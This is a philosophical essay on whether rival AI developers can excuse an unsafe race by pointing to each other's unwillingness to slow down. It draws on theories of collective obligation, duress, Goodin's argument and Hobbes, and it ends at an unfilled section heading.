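Developers sometimes make a broader claim, such as "nobody can stop this race" or "the industry has no choice". B's refusal cannot support this claim about what all the developers can do together, because B is one of them. A trade association arguing for both companies would therefore have a weaker case than either company arguing for itself. It would have to show that the slowdown would have failed even if both had tried, for example because neither could check whether the other was keeping to the limits.

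### A duty addressed to nobody

Some philosophers object to saying that a set of rivals *ought* to do anything. Lawford-Smith writes that drawing "an arbitrary line around some set of persons" does not make them a collective. A collective needs some organisation, such as a formal or informal decision procedure, and without a collective there can be no collective obligation. Albertzart quotes Lawford-Smith's sharper statement from 2015 that unorganised groups have no duties "because there is nothing that they could do".

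A duty is supposed to guide someone's conduct. If a critic says that "the AI companies" ought to slow down together, each company can still decide only for itself, and what it should do may depend on what the others will do. The critic has expressed a wish about the outcome without telling anyone who can act what to do.

Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, accepts this objection for duties but not for abilities. She argues that a group can have an ability without being an agent. For example, a mob can be able to storm the U.S. Capitol although no member could do so alone, because the members' actions succeed only when they are coordinated. The mob would still have this ability if other people replaced some of its members. Its ability also explains the result better than a long list of what each person could do.

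However, only something that can make decisions can have a duty, and Collins argues that large unorganised groups cannot make decisions. She concludes that humanity is probably able to alleviate global warming but has no duty to do so. Individual people and governments may still have duties of their own.

Collins limits this conclusion to large groups such as humanity or all carbon emitters. She sets aside small rescue cases, where it is harder to say whether the people involved have begun to form an agent. A and B are only two companies, and the best reply to the objection concerns such small groups.

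The reply is that a joint duty can be addressed to several ordinary agents. Anne Schwenkenbecher, whose view Albertzart criticises, holds that agents who jointly ought to do something must jointly be able to do it, but need not form a single agent. Suppose two ships with tangled anchors are blocking a harbour, and the harbour master orders the captains to clear the channel. She is speaking to two people, not to a third agent composed of them. Each captain hears the order and knows that the other has heard it, and they can work out what each must do. A and B are in a similar position because each knows who the other is and can contact it.

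Albertzart's objection to Schwenkenbecher is that calling an ability "joint" does not explain how the captains can control it when neither controls the other. That is a good objection to the theory, but the harbour master's order still has a point because both captains know what to do next. A more serious problem for the analogy is that the captains' task is clear, whereas A and B would have to settle what to limit and how to check it. Telling A and B to slow down together gives them much less guidance, although it gives both a reason to start talking.

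The escape condition does not depend on settling this dispute, because an escape can be available to people who have no shared duty to take it. How a shared duty would fall on each company is a separate question. If Collins is right that groups can have abilities without duties, A and B may have been able to avoid the race even though they had no duties as a pair. Critics could then still reject the claim that the race was unavoidable, but they would have to base any blame on what each company did.

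### Two companies, all the leading developers, or states as well

So far A and B have been the only developers in the race. If a third developer, C, is a few months behind them and will not slow down, A and B can still both slow down, but doing so is no longer an escape, because the danger they fear will come from C instead.

Adding C and every other leading developer solves this problem, but makes agreement harder. Suppose there are five developers and each has an 80 per cent chance of being willing to join. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would join would be about 33 per cent, and the chance that at least four would join would be about 74 per cent. Their decisions would not be independent, because one refusal gives the others a reason to refuse. But the example shows that agreement could be much more likely if a slowdown can work without one of the developers.

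These figures measure willingness, but by Lawford-Smith's method the five developers are able to slow down together as long as each can do its part, even if it is very unlikely that all of them will. It is also hard to say which developers the group must include, because a new company could enter the race and make a slowdown by the original five insufficient.

Adding a state changes the answer more than adding another company does, because a state can bind companies that do not agree. If all the leading developers were in one country, its legislature could limit their pace and remove obstacles to an agreement between them, such as competition law. That would satisfy Stemplowska's constraint, because the state is a single agent that could carry out the whole slowdown. For A, asking the government for binding limits would resemble going to the police in the duress cases. The help might not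 come, but A would not need B's consent to ask for it.

If A and B are in different countries, their governments face the same problem. Each may fear that the other will let its companies race ahead, and no world legislature can bind them both. Governments may still be able to act together. Albertzart notes that organised groups can act jointly, and gives the coalition of states in the 1990–1991 Gulf War as an example. Those states fought on the same side without answering to a common authority.

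A critic who says that developers could have stopped the race should therefore say which parties were needed and check that their cooperation would have been enough. Anyone who says that nobody could have stopped it has to rule out every combination of parties, including those that include governments.

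## Does what rivals could do together put a duty on each of them?

Even if A and B could slow down together, it does not follow that either company must do anything about it. Philosophers who think joint options create duties for individuals disagree about what those duties are. Most of their accounts require A to do something before B has agreed, but few require A to slow down alone.

### A duty that A and B share

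In *Essentially Shared Obligations*, Björnsson (2014) describes Alice, Bertha and Claudia, who live around a lake and use a solvent when they paint their boats. They learn that the solvent is killing the fish. Disposing of it safely would be a minor hassle, and the fish will survive if at least two of the three stop polluting. Many people would say that the three ought to save the fish. But if Bertha and Claudia carry on, Alice cannot save the fish, and if they both stop, the fish will survive whatever she does. In either case it is hard to say that Alice has an obligation to save them. Björnsson concludes that the three share an obligation that none of them need have individually.

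Björnsson supports this with a definition of obligation that covers both individuals and groups. Roughly, someone has an obligation to do something if she would do it, in the normal way, if she had the concern that others can reasonably demand of her. For a group, the test is what would happen if all its members had that concern. If Alice, Bertha and Claudia all cared enough about the fish, enough of them would stop polluting for the fish to live. The three can have this obligation without forming a single agent, because each of them can already care and act. He thus avoids the objection that unorganised groups cannot have duties.

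By this definition, A and B share an obligation to slow down if proper concern for the public would lead them to do so. B's refusal does not cancel the obligation, because B would not refuse if it cared enough. Björnsson allows an exception when even properly motivated parties would believe that the others were unwilling. This exception might cover two careful developers who have no way to convince each other that they are willing to slow down.

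It does not follow that A must slow down now. In another version of the lake case, each polluter knows that the other two refuse to stop, and that if she stopped alone, the fish would die a little sooner, because a small drop in pollution would stress the ecosystem without saving it. Björnsson thinks no individual would then be obligated to stop, and each might even be obligated not to, but the three would still share an obligation to save the fish. He admits this has "a whiff of paradox" but argues that it is consistent. If the three cared enough, each would think it at least possible that the others would help, and would do her part.

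The competitive plea has the same structure, since A claims that slowing down alone would make things worse. Björnsson could accept that claim and still blame A and B jointly for the race.

He also proposes a duty that falls on each member separately. When people would be more likely to achieve an important end if they knew how willing the others were, each has a pro tanto obligation (one that other considerations can outweigh) to make her own readiness known. She might make an explicit offer or "some modest first contribution". For A, this would mean telling B that it is ready to slow down, or perhaps taking a small step such as delaying one release, but not giving up the lead.

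Wringe, in *Collective Obligations*, also accepts joint duties, and argues that they explain individual ones. In his example, two people share an office whose roof has begun to collapse, and they can warn the right person only by email. One can describe the damage but cannot use email, and the other is good with computers but knows nothing about roofs. Wringe thinks the pair has a duty to send the warning, and this is why one must dictate the message and the other must type it. If they swapped skills, their individual tasks would swap too, but the pair's duty would stay the same. He infers that the joint duty is more basic than the individual ones.

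Wringe also considers a case in which one of the two despises the other, who may be a malicious gossip or a convicted criminal, and the first wonders whether he really has to cooperate. A natural answer is that they share the problem and neither can solve it alone. We could give A the same answer if it asked why it should deal with a rival it distrusts. What A must do would then depend on what it can contribute. For example, if A knew how to measure the computing power a training run uses, it would have to offer the method, and B would have to let A use it.

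A critic could explain the office case without a joint obligation by saying that each person has a basic duty to join a suitable scheme for preventing harm. Wringe replies that the critic must then explain why the joint obligation seems so natural. The dispute makes little difference to A, because both views require it to work with B. A bigger limitation is that the office case is easy, since neither person loses by going first or gains if the other fails.

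### Reasoning from what "we" can do

A further question is how A should reason about its choice. In *Collective Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher (2019) imagines two hikers who find a third trapped under a fallen tree that they can lift only together. Each might ask what is best given the other's choice, and conclude that she must help if the other does. If both reason this way, each may wait for the other to start. If neither helps, neither has broken her conditional duty, because the other did not help.

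Schwenkenbecher thinks that people in such cases often begin with the best thing that "we" can do and then work out their own part in it, which she calls we-reasoning. The hiker sees that lifting the tree together is the best option, so she walks over and calls to the other.

A simple game shows why the starting point matters. *Group-Based Reasons for Action* (Woodard, 2003) gives a version of this game in which two players each choose High or Low. The outcome is worth 10 if both choose High, 6 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. A player who expects the other to choose Low does best by choosing Low, which yields 6 instead of 0. A player who expects High does best by choosing High. So if each player only looks for the best reply to the other, they could settle on Low without either making a mistake. To see that both should choose High, they must compare the two joint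 choices, which are worth 10 and 6.

Some people explain the choice of High more simply, as the better bet for a player who does not know what the other will do. Schwenkenbecher replies that we-reasoning also explains cooperation in games where betting would not lead to it, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the other does.

A and B also risk settling on the worse of two outcomes, because each races when it expects the other to race. We-reasoning would lead both to slow down. But by A's own account, racing protects its position whatever B does, while slowing down exposes it to a loss. Low offers no such protection in the game, since it yields nothing if the other player chooses High.

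Another of Schwenkenbecher's examples differs from A's choice in the same way. Two people sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each has a red button, and if both press, a person trapped under a log will go free. Schwenkenbecher hopes most readers will agree that each should press without knowing what the other will do. Someone who presses the button in vain loses nothing, and if the same were true of A, A should slow down now. But a developer that slows down in vain may lose a great deal.

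On Schwenkenbecher's account, parties have a joint obligation only if a conscientious person in each party's position would have reason to think the joint option best and to work out her own part from it. The parties must also be jointly able to do the task, and it must not burden them unduly or conflict with more important obligations. Developer A could argue that the risk of losing to its rival B makes A's part too burdensome. That argument is weaker if B has already joined the slowdown.

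She admits she has no simple rule for when people should we-reason. Sometimes they should unless they have reason to expect the others to defect, and sometimes only if they have reason to expect cooperation. This leaves A's case open, because A may not know what B would do. However, she ties a person's obligations to the evidence a conscientious person would gather, and she thinks each party should give the others evidence of its willingness. If one hiker hesitates, the other should try to persuade her and not treat her reluctance as fixed. If A never asked B, it would fail this test, even if its guess about B was reasonable.

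If one hiker refuses despite good evidence that the rescue is possible and best, Schwenkenbecher thinks the two hikers have jointly failed the trapped man but that only the one who refused may be to blame. So A could share in a joint failure without deserving blame, provided it had done what it could to persuade B.

A race between several developers also raises the question of who must take part in slowing it down. Schwenkenbecher's later chapter, *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, gives the example of a heavy table that exactly two people can lift when three are present. It would be arbitrary to say which two have the duty, so she places a joint obligation on all three to see to it that two of them lift while the third keeps out of the way. Similarly, if a slowdown needed only four of five developers, none of them could ignore the matter on the ground that the other four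 were enough. All five would first have to settle who would do what.

### A duty to organise

Collins reaches a similar practical result without accepting joint duties for unorganised groups. Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, discusses her example of beachgoers who can save a drowning swimmer only by forming a human chain. In Collins's view, the beachgoers have no joint duty to save the swimmer yet, because they are not yet a group that can act. Each beachgoer instead has what she calls a collectivization duty, a duty to take steps towards forming such a group.

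Schwenkenbecher summarises the conditions for this duty. The task must be morally pressing. Either nobody must already have a duty to deal with it, or too many of those who do must be failing. If everyone took steps to organise, the resulting group would have to acquire a duty to perform the task. Each person must be able to take those steps without an unreasonable burden, and other people must not be about to form a group with a stronger duty.

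Each person first has a duty to take steps towards forming the group, responding to what the others do. Once the group exists, it has a duty to perform the task. After it assigns roles, each member has a duty to carry out hers.

A and B would first set up something that can decide for both of them, such as a joint body with the power to limit training. That body would then have a duty to arrange a slowdown, and A would have to slow down once the body gave it a limit. So A can have a duty to attempt coordination without a duty to slow down alone. If B never joins, the body never exists, and A's duty to slow down never arises in this way.

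The cost condition applies to the steps towards organising, not to the task itself. Developers usually object to what they would lose by slowing down while their rivals raced ahead. That objection doesn't defeat a duty to propose a joint body, because A could make the proposal while keeping its place in the race. A would have to show that the proposal itself was too burdensome, for example because competition law forbade the talks.

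Aas objects that Collins cannot explain what goes wrong if the beachgoers are all disgracefully lazy and the swimmer drowns. Collins would say each of them wrongly failed to organise. But since the others were lazy, none of them could have expected to achieve anything by trying, so Aas doubts that any of them had a duty to try. He thinks the group failed in its duty to save the swimmer, because its members were not willing to help if others would.

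Aas's objection is strongest when each beachgoer knows how lazy the others are. A beachgoer who never called out could not be sure that nobody would have come, and calling out would have taken almost no effort. A is in a similar position if it has never made B a proposal. The objection is stronger if B has already rejected several serious proposals, because another would probably fail too.

Schwenkenbecher objects to accounts like Collins's for a different reason. Suppose a motorcyclist is trapped under a burning car, which the passers-by can lift only together. If each passer-by has a duty only to contribute or organise, nobody has a duty to free him. By the same reasoning, Collins could blame A and B for not trying to organise but could not say that the pair had a duty to end the race. This matters for judging the industry as a whole, but less for A's plea of duress, which concerns A's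 own conduct.

### When the others will not do their part

If organising fails, A needs to know what it still owes. Lawford-Smith's answer, which Aas uses as his starting point, is that a member of a group with a duty must do her part unless she reasonably believes that too few others will do theirs.

Aas thinks Lawford-Smith's rule demands too much of members' beliefs and too little of their motives. Suppose that only the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula can remove him, and only by killing him. No guard can do this alone, and surveillance prevents them from planning it together. Each guard thinks his colleagues are decent men, so he cannot reasonably conclude that they would refuse to join him. But he cannot be confident that they would join him either, and a failed attempt would have horrible consequences for him. Aas concludes that reasonable doubt about the others is enough to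 free each guard from a duty to strike first, even though he lacks the belief that the rule requires.

In a second version, some of the guards are less decent than they seem and would falter if an attempt began. These guards have the same reasonable doubts as the others and, like them, do nothing. But Aas thinks they are at fault because they are not ready to act. He therefore proposes that a member may hold back only if she reasonably doubts that the others will act and is prepared to do her part if she becomes sufficiently certain that they will.

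Under this rule, A does not have to slow down while it has reasonable doubts about B, but it must be prepared to slow down if those doubts go away. If A would have raced even if B had been willing to cooperate, B's refusal does not clear A of blame. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether A meets this condition, because as long as B keeps racing, A may behave the same whether or not it is prepared to slow down.

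Being ready to cooperate can also include being ready to remove obstacles to cooperation. Lawford-Smith thought that mistrust made it impossible for the German military to overthrow Hitler. Aas replies that this depends on whether the officers could have reduced the mistrust. He supposes that an old code of honour stopped them from telling the lies they needed to get around the secret police. If they could have given up the code, they could have begun to signal their willingness to one another. They would then have had to be willing to take these steps too, unless doing so was too dangerous or the lies were wrong even for that purpose. Similarly, if A and B cannot slow down until they can check each other's training, being ready to slow down includes being ready to work on the checks.

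But Aas makes this further duty conditional too. Each member must be willing to help remove the obstacles if the others will also help. A and B could then both be willing to discuss checks, yet each wait for the other to show interest first. Björnsson's duty to make one's readiness known fits this problem better, because A can state its readiness before B has shown any interest.

Aas accepts that a supposed joint duty can fail for other reasons. If sharks surround the swimmer, perhaps nobody has to be ready to go in. If too few beachgoers can swim, they cannot do their parts. If they share no language, they may all be ready and still fail to form a chain. If neither A nor B can make a promise the other would trust, they are most like the beachgoers who share no language.

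### A reason to slow down alone

On the arguments so far, A has little reason to slow down if B firmly refuses, but Woodard argues that A may still have some. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of George, a newly qualified chemist with a young family, whose only job offer is to develop chemical weapons. If George refuses, another chemist will take the job and do it equally well. Woodard thinks George still has a reason to refuse, because the chemists could together stop the research by turning down such jobs, and refusing is George's part in that. Woodard calls this a group-based reason, because it depends on the value of what the group could do and not on the effects of George's refusal alone.

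Many philosophers who accept group-based reasons add what Woodard calls the willingness requirement. Under this requirement, a person has such a reason only if enough other members of the group are willing to cooperate. George would then have no group-based reason to refuse the job, because the other chemists want it.

Woodard rejects the requirement by comparing a group with a single person. Someone deciding whether to volunteer for six months may predict that her motivation will sometimes fail. That prediction may weaken her reasons for volunteering, but she still has the option. In the same way, Woodard argues, the chemists still have the option of stopping the research as long as each of them could refuse to do it. Their unwillingness weakens George's reason but does not remove it.

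Woodard acknowledges an important difference between the two cases. A volunteer's decision can affect whether her prediction comes true, while George's may have no effect on the other chemists. Woodard replies that predictions are irrelevant to what options people have, whether or not those people can influence what is predicted. This is persuasive about the group's options. It is less clear that an option only the group has should guide a member who cannot bring it about, though Woodard claims only that it gives the member some reason to act.

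George's situation is close to A's, since both can say that someone else will do the work if they refuse. Woodard (2017), in *Three Conceptions of Group-Based Reasons*, describes a starker case, in which a man called Paddy has an opponent who cancels out whatever he does. Each could cut his carbon emissions by 100 grams, and the environment would benefit only if they cut 200 grams between them. But whenever Paddy cuts 100 grams, his opponent emits 100 grams more, so Paddy's cut does neither good nor harm. Woodard thinks Paddy may still have a reason to make it, but recognises that some readers will disagree. He expects more readers to agree that a shopper who discovers that a lampshade is made of human skin has a reason not to buy it, even if another buyer is waiting.

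If B sped up by exactly as much as A slowed down, A would be in Paddy's position. A's slowdown would not change the danger to the public, but Woodard would say A still had some reason to slow down.

The competitive plea goes further and claims that a lone slowdown would increase the danger. Woodard gives the example of a driver who switches to the other side of the road when nobody else does. Even if it would be better for everyone to switch, she could kill somebody by switching alone. Defenders of the willingness requirement say that without it, people would have to act in such reckless ways. Woodard answers that there can be several kinds of reasons for and against an act. The driver may have a group-based reason to switch, but the likely deaths give her a much stronger reason not to.

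In the lake case where a lone effort makes the fish die sooner, Björnsson thinks Alice may have no reason to stop polluting. Woodard could say she has a reason but the harm outweighs it. On either view, she may keep polluting. The difference matters more when the harm is small or uncertain, because the reason Woodard describes might then outweigh it.

Much therefore depends on who would be harmed if A slowed down alone. If it would mainly be A's investors and staff, A is like George, who Woodard thinks ought to refuse the job even though his family needs the money. If B would use its lead so carelessly that more of the public would suffer than if A had kept going, A is more like the driver. A developer has an obvious interest in describing its own losses as dangers to the public, so its word on this should not be enough. The answer may also differ between steps. A could perhaps delay one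 release by a month without giving B a dangerous advantage, even if pausing for a year would be reckless.

One problem with Woodard's view is that it gives people reasons to play their part in a huge number of worthwhile projects that nobody else will join. He considers limiting the view to cases where the others' refusal is unreasonable, but does not commit to this. With that limit, A might have no group-based reason to slow down if B had good grounds for refusing, for example because A had broken an earlier promise.

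### Four candidate duties

These accounts suggest four possible answers to what A must do while B has not agreed to slow down.

| Candidate duty | Support | Consequence for A's plea |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down whatever B does | Woodard, as a reason that is sometimes decisive; Wringe and Schwenkenbecher, as a pro tanto duty | A cannot justify racing if the duty prevails, but may still have an excuse |
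| Slow down if B will | Aas, who adds that A must be ready | The plea fails if A knew that B would join, or was never ready to join itself |
| Work to make a joint slowdown possible | Collins; Björnsson and Schwenkenbecher, at least as a duty to show willingness | The plea is in doubt if A never tried |
| None | None of these accounts as a general rule | The joint escape does not count against A |

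Some philosophers' views support a duty to slow down whatever rivals do, but only a duty that other considerations can outweigh. Schwenkenbecher allows that a bystander may have such a duty to help even when she knows that too few others will. Aas quotes a 2014 article in which Wringe assigns a similar duty to every member of a group that has an all-out obligation. Aas, however, finds it implausible that people have duties to do pointless things. For example, a tow-truck driver need not hitch up a car if the company's owner has provided nowhere to take it.

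Even if A had an overriding duty to slow down without its rivals, it would lose only its justification. A could still claim to be excused, because slowing down alone would not have removed the threat.

A duty for A to slow down only if B will is easier to accept but is too weak by itself. A and B could both be sincere yet wait for each other indefinitely, and each would still have its plea while the danger to the public grew. Aas's readiness requirement rules out a developer that would never have joined, but it does not ensure that either of two ready developers will speak first.

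The duty to work for a joint slowdown fills this gap. Björnsson and Collins disagree about whether unorganised groups can have duties, but both think each member should take a first step. This duty also fits the escape condition better than the other duties do, because A can try this without its rivals' cooperation.

The answer is less clear if A never tried and B would have refused anyway. Under *Bailey*, A's failure to try could be enough to defeat its plea. Under *Hudson and Taylor*, the plea would fail only if A had passed up a chance to make the threat ineffective. A proposal that B would have refused was no such chance, so A might keep its excuse for racing but still deserve blame for not making the proposal.

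The claim that A has no duty at all is hard to defend as a general rule. According to Schwenkenbecher, even Lawford-Smith, who denies that unorganised groups have duties, thinks individuals should take steps towards forming a group that can act. A might still have no duty in a particular case, if any attempt would be hopeless or far too dangerous. But A would have to show this from facts about B and the risks of approaching it, not just from the fact that A controls only half of a joint slowdown.

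## Can every rival be excused by the others' unwillingness?

Company A may say it had no duty to slow down because company B would have refused to join. B can say the same about A. If both excuses succeed, neither company is to blame for a race that the two could have ended. Goodin (2012) argues in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* that unwilling parties cannot excuse each other in this way.

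### Goodin's argument

Goodin's first premise is that unwillingness alone does not excuse anyone for neglecting a duty. A man who promised to drive his neighbour to hospital cannot excuse himself by saying he does not feel like driving.

His second premise concerns joint ventures in which each person's part is necessary. If the others refuse to do their parts, their refusal excuses me, provided I was genuinely willing to do mine if they did theirs. Suppose it takes two people to carry the neighbour to the car, and one refuses. The other, who was ready to lift, has an excuse for not lifting.

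Goodin concludes that when everyone is unwilling, no one can use the others' unwillingness as an excuse. If neither man would have lifted the neighbour, neither can excuse himself by the other's refusal, because he was unwilling too. Each is left with only his own unwillingness, which does not excuse him.

The conclusion depends on the premise that others' unwillingness excuses a developer only if that developer was itself willing to slow down. A could object that B's refusal made a mutual slowdown impossible whatever A wanted, so A's own attitude is irrelevant. After all, a man in a locked room has no duty to leave, even if he is happy to stay.

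Goodin could reply that an excuse depends on why a person acted as well as what she could have done. Suppose the bank clerk had already agreed to open the vault for a share of the money, and then a robber who knew nothing of this plan pulled a gun. The gun would have forced an honest clerk to open the vault, but it is not why this clerk opened it, and few people would excuse her. Similarly, B's refusal is not why an unwilling A kept racing.

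Aas illustrates Goodin's worry with a tow-truck company whose staff don't care about their jobs. They don't tow the cars they have agreed to tow, and none of them checks whether the others would help. If each had a duty only when the others were doing their parts, none would have to do anything, a result Aas calls ridiculous.

### Who has an excuse?

Suppose A and B are both willing to slow down and both know it. Neither can excuse its racing by the other's unwillingness, because neither is unwilling. They should slow down, and normally they will. If something other than unwillingness stops them, such as a law against the agreement, that obstacle may excuse them. Aas makes a similar point about a person who is prepared to fire a gun when ordered but whose gun jams. He was still prepared in the sense that matters, because he would have fired if he could.

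But two willing companies can still wait for each other indefinitely. Aas notes that Goodin therefore requires a more complicated kind of willingness. A must be ready to slow down if B does, and also if B *would* follow. So if B has promised to follow, A has to move first, and B then has to keep its promise.

If A is willing and B is not, Goodin's argument excuses A but not B. B cannot blame A's unwillingness, because A was willing. Even if B never knew this, B has no excuse, since it would have refused anyway. A's excuse covers only its failure to do its part in the mutual slowdown. If A could have tested its models more carefully without B's help, B's refusal does not excuse A for skipping the tests.

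If neither company is willing to cooperate, neither is excused by the other's unwillingness, even if it is right that the other would have refused, because it would have refused too.

The same reasoning applies to a larger group. Suppose a slowdown needs any four of five developers. If only one refuses, its refusal excuses nobody, because the other four can go ahead. If two refuse, the three willing developers have an excuse, but neither of the two that refused is excused by the other's refusal.

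### Two willing developers that still race

In the troubling case, A and B are both willing to slow down, but each doubts that the other is, so both keep racing. Goodin's second premise does not directly excuse either of them, because it applies when the other party is unwilling, and here both are willing. If A has an excuse, it must be that A reasonably believed, or at least suspected, that B would refuse.

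Such a mistake can clear A of blame. Lawford-Smith argues that a duty must be practical, so a man has no duty to rescue a child drowning in his swimming pool if he has no way of knowing the child is there. She therefore makes a group member's duty depend on what he reasonably believes the others will do. She notes that some people would instead say the duty depends on what the others will actually do, and that a mistaken belief is only an excuse. On either view, A is not to blame if it had good grounds for its mistake about B.

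Vogel (2015), in *Responsibility in the Commons*, describes a similar situation. He thinks he would give up his job if that would end global warming, but it would not. He then imagines that everyone else privately feels the same. Each person's sacrifice would still be pointless without some public guarantee that the others would make theirs, so the planet would keep warming even though everyone was willing to solve the problem.

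If A and B are both blameless, it is unclear whether anyone is to blame for the race. Lawford-Smith holds that a group can be blameworthy for failing in its duty even when none of its members is. On her account, the furniture company could be blameworthy in this way if each mover reasonably but wrongly expected the others to run away from the trapped child. But she applies this only to organised groups, and A and B do not form one. Aas allows unorganised groups to have duties, but he thinks there may be nobody to blame if all the members were ready to act but their readiness could not produce joint action. So the public could suffer from a race that neither company wanted and have no one to hold responsible.

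However, this result holds only if A and B had no good way to learn about each other. Suppose two flatmates would each gladly pay half the cost of a new smoke alarm. Each assumes the other is too stingy to pay, so neither mentions it, and a fire destroys the flat. Their beliefs about each other may have been reasonable, but they could have learned the truth by asking. They are at fault for not asking, even though both were willing to pay.

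A and B would be at fault in the same way if they could safely have revealed that they were willing to slow down but stayed silent. If a single conversation would probably have led to a slowdown, it seems too generous to treat the silence as a separate fault and still excuse them for racing, because each company would be partly responsible for the doubt it offers as an excuse. A would have a much better excuse if it had made its willingness clear and still had good reason to doubt B. Goodin's argument leaves open what counts in practice as making this clear.

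### Can anyone tell whether a developer is willing?

While the race goes on, outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer is willing to cooperate. Claiming to be willing is easy, so a developer could do it just to be excused.

Goodin could answer that a condition can be correct even when it is hard to check. The jury in *Hudson and Taylor* should have decided whether a threat had overborne the women's will, though nobody could observe that directly either. Whether A has an excuse is also a separate question from who must prove it. If outsiders cannot tell whether A was willing, they may reasonably ask A for evidence, as the U.S. Supreme Court did when it asked the prisoners in *Bailey* to show an effort to surrender.

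A company may also be wrong about what it would do. A's chief executive might sincerely say that A would join a slowdown, but the board might turn down a real offer from B because it worried about revenue. That sincerity would not be enough to excuse A. Aas similarly blames those of Caligula's guards who would falter, however well they thought of themselves.

Blaming a company for a weakness it did not know it had may be less harsh than it seems, because a company can check for such weaknesses in ways a frightened guard cannot. A's board, for example, could decide in advance which limits it would accept and what it would need from B. If the board refuses even to discuss this, A's executives have little reason to be confident that A is willing.

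Willingness can also be partial. Suppose A would accept a slowdown of up to three months and B would accept one of up to a year. If safety researchers need six months to find the dangers in the next models, A is unwilling to slow down for long enough. Goodin's condition then excuses B but not A for the lack of a six-month slowdown. But if a three-month slowdown would do some good and each knows that the other would accept it, neither has an excuse for failing to slow down for three months. So it makes little sense to ask whether a company is willing without saying what it is willing to do.

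The hardest disagreements are about terms. A, which is ahead, might agree to freeze training immediately, because that would preserve its lead. B might agree to a freeze only after it has caught up. Each can say that it is willing and the other is not.

Goodin could reply that being willing means being ready to do a fair share, so a company that insists on terms no reasonable rival would accept is really refusing. This answer works well when A demands that B hand over its most valuable research, but less well when several sets of terms are fair and each company wants the set that favours it. A company still counts as willing if it would accept any of the fair sets rather than let the talks fail. If A and B would both rather race than give up their preferred terms, neither is willing in this sense, and their disagreement excuses neither of them. But people may reasonably disagree about which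 terms are fair, so Goodin's condition will not always give a clear answer.

### Treating a refusal as a fact

A excuses itself by treating B's refusal as a fixed fact, but it cannot treat its own reluctance that way. Philosophers have debated whether a person may plan around his own future failings, often using the case of the procrastinating professor. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed this case in 1986 as a variation on an earlier example by Holly Smith.

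It would be best for the professor to accept the book review and write it. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and nobody will review the book, which is the worst outcome, as Chung notes in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (2019). If he declines, someone else can review it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains the two main views. Actualists think that the professor's duty depends partly on what he would do, so he ought to decline. Possibilists think that it depends on what he could do, and since he could accept and write the review, he ought to accept.

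Both views have awkward consequences. If the professor accepts, as possibilists say he should, the worst outcome will follow. Actualism seems to let him escape a duty just because of his bad character. In the encyclopedia's extreme example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody, but actualists seem forced to say that he ought to kill one person today.

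Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, accept that the professor ought to say no and also that he ought to say yes and write the review. He cannot do both, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they explain how he could still do everything he ought to do. If he said yes and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write it, so he would lose his reason to say no.

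Suppose B offers A a one-year slowdown, and A's managers predict that A would cheat after three months. An actualist might say that A should turn the offer down, since a broken agreement could be worse than none. But this would not excuse A, because A could keep the agreement. On Jackson and Pargetter's view, A also ought to accept the offer and keep to it.

Timmerman makes the same point more directly in defending a hybrid view. He distinguishes a practical "ought", which takes a person's failings into account, from what is morally right. In the practical sense, someone sometimes ought to do a wrong act now to stop herself from doing a worse one later, but the act is still wrong. A's managers might therefore be wise to reject an agreement they expect to break, but A would still be to blame for rejecting it.

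B's refusal differs from A's own because A does not control B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the possibilist Michael Zimmerman holds that what matters is what a person can control. A possibilist can therefore let A plan around B's refusal while forbidding A to plan around its own. Actualists and possibilists disagree about whether A's own failings can change its duty, but both can accept that B's refusal can change it.

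This does not allow A to treat every prediction about B as settled. Philosophers called securitists hold that what a person would do later affects her present duty only if she cannot control it now. It seems reasonable to apply a similar test to B. If a credible offer from A would change B's mind, A cannot treat B's refusal as a fact outside its control. If B would refuse whatever A did, A may plan around the refusal. Woodard would say that A still has some reason to slow down, because he denies that a person's reasons to cooperate depend on others' willingness.

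An outsider can treat both refusals as facts. A government that expects A and B never to agree has good reason to consider a law, but its prediction excuses neither company. Similarly, a friend who knows that the professor will not write the review might advise him to decline, but that advice would not excuse his laziness.

The difference between excuse and justification limits Goodin's argument. Suppose neither A nor B is willing to join a slowdown, and a developer that slowed down alone would leave the lead to a careless rival. Racing might then be the least harmful thing each company can do, given the other's refusal. An act can be the lesser evil even if the person who does it has bad motives, so both companies might be able to justify racing although neither has an excuse. But these justifications would not cover their unwillingness, because each could have been ready to join a slowdown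 without giving up any of its lead while the other refused. The justifications also would not cover the race as a whole, because each depends on the other company's refusal.

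## How does doubt about the rivals change the duty?

Developer A seldom knows whether B would join a slowdown. A reasonable view is that this doubt matters a great deal to whether A must slow down, but much less to whether it must offer to. Ignoring the doubt might require A to give up its position on a guess, while waiting for certainty would mean that A almost never owed anything.

Hobbes gave an early version of this view in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people with no government, each free to do whatever he thought would keep him alive, would live in a state of war. His first law of nature is that everyone ought to seek peace "as far as he has hope of obtaining it". A person who cannot obtain it may use every advantage of war. The second law requires each person to give up his unlimited freedom if others are willing to do the same. If they are not, he may keep it, because giving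 it up alone would expose him as prey, "which no man is bound to".

Promises do not help much when a developer doubts its rivals. Hobbes held that when two people agree to do something later and nobody can enforce the agreement, any reasonable suspicion makes it void, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. A power strong enough to compel them both would remove the difficulty.

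In the following chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature* in Standard Ebooks' edition, Hobbes says that the laws of nature always bind *in foro interno*, in conscience, so a person must always want them to take effect. They do not always bind *in foro externo*, in action, because someone who kept his promises where nobody else did would bring about "his own certain ruin". But Hobbes says that a person who breaks the laws despite having enough security that others will keep them is seeking war. He adds that the laws are easy to keep because they demand only an "unfeigned and constant endeavour".

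On this view, A's doubts about B can suspend its duty to slow down, but not its duty to want a slowdown and work for one. Aas similarly requires group members to be ready to act. However, A should probably accept more risk than Hobbes's person would, because he is protecting his own life, while A is protecting a business and exposing the public to danger. Hobbes also lets a person off too easily if any reasonable suspicion is enough, since rivals nearly always have some ground for suspicion. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, offers a way to examine how much doubt it should take to suspend the duty to slow down.

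### Assurance games and prisoner's dilemmas

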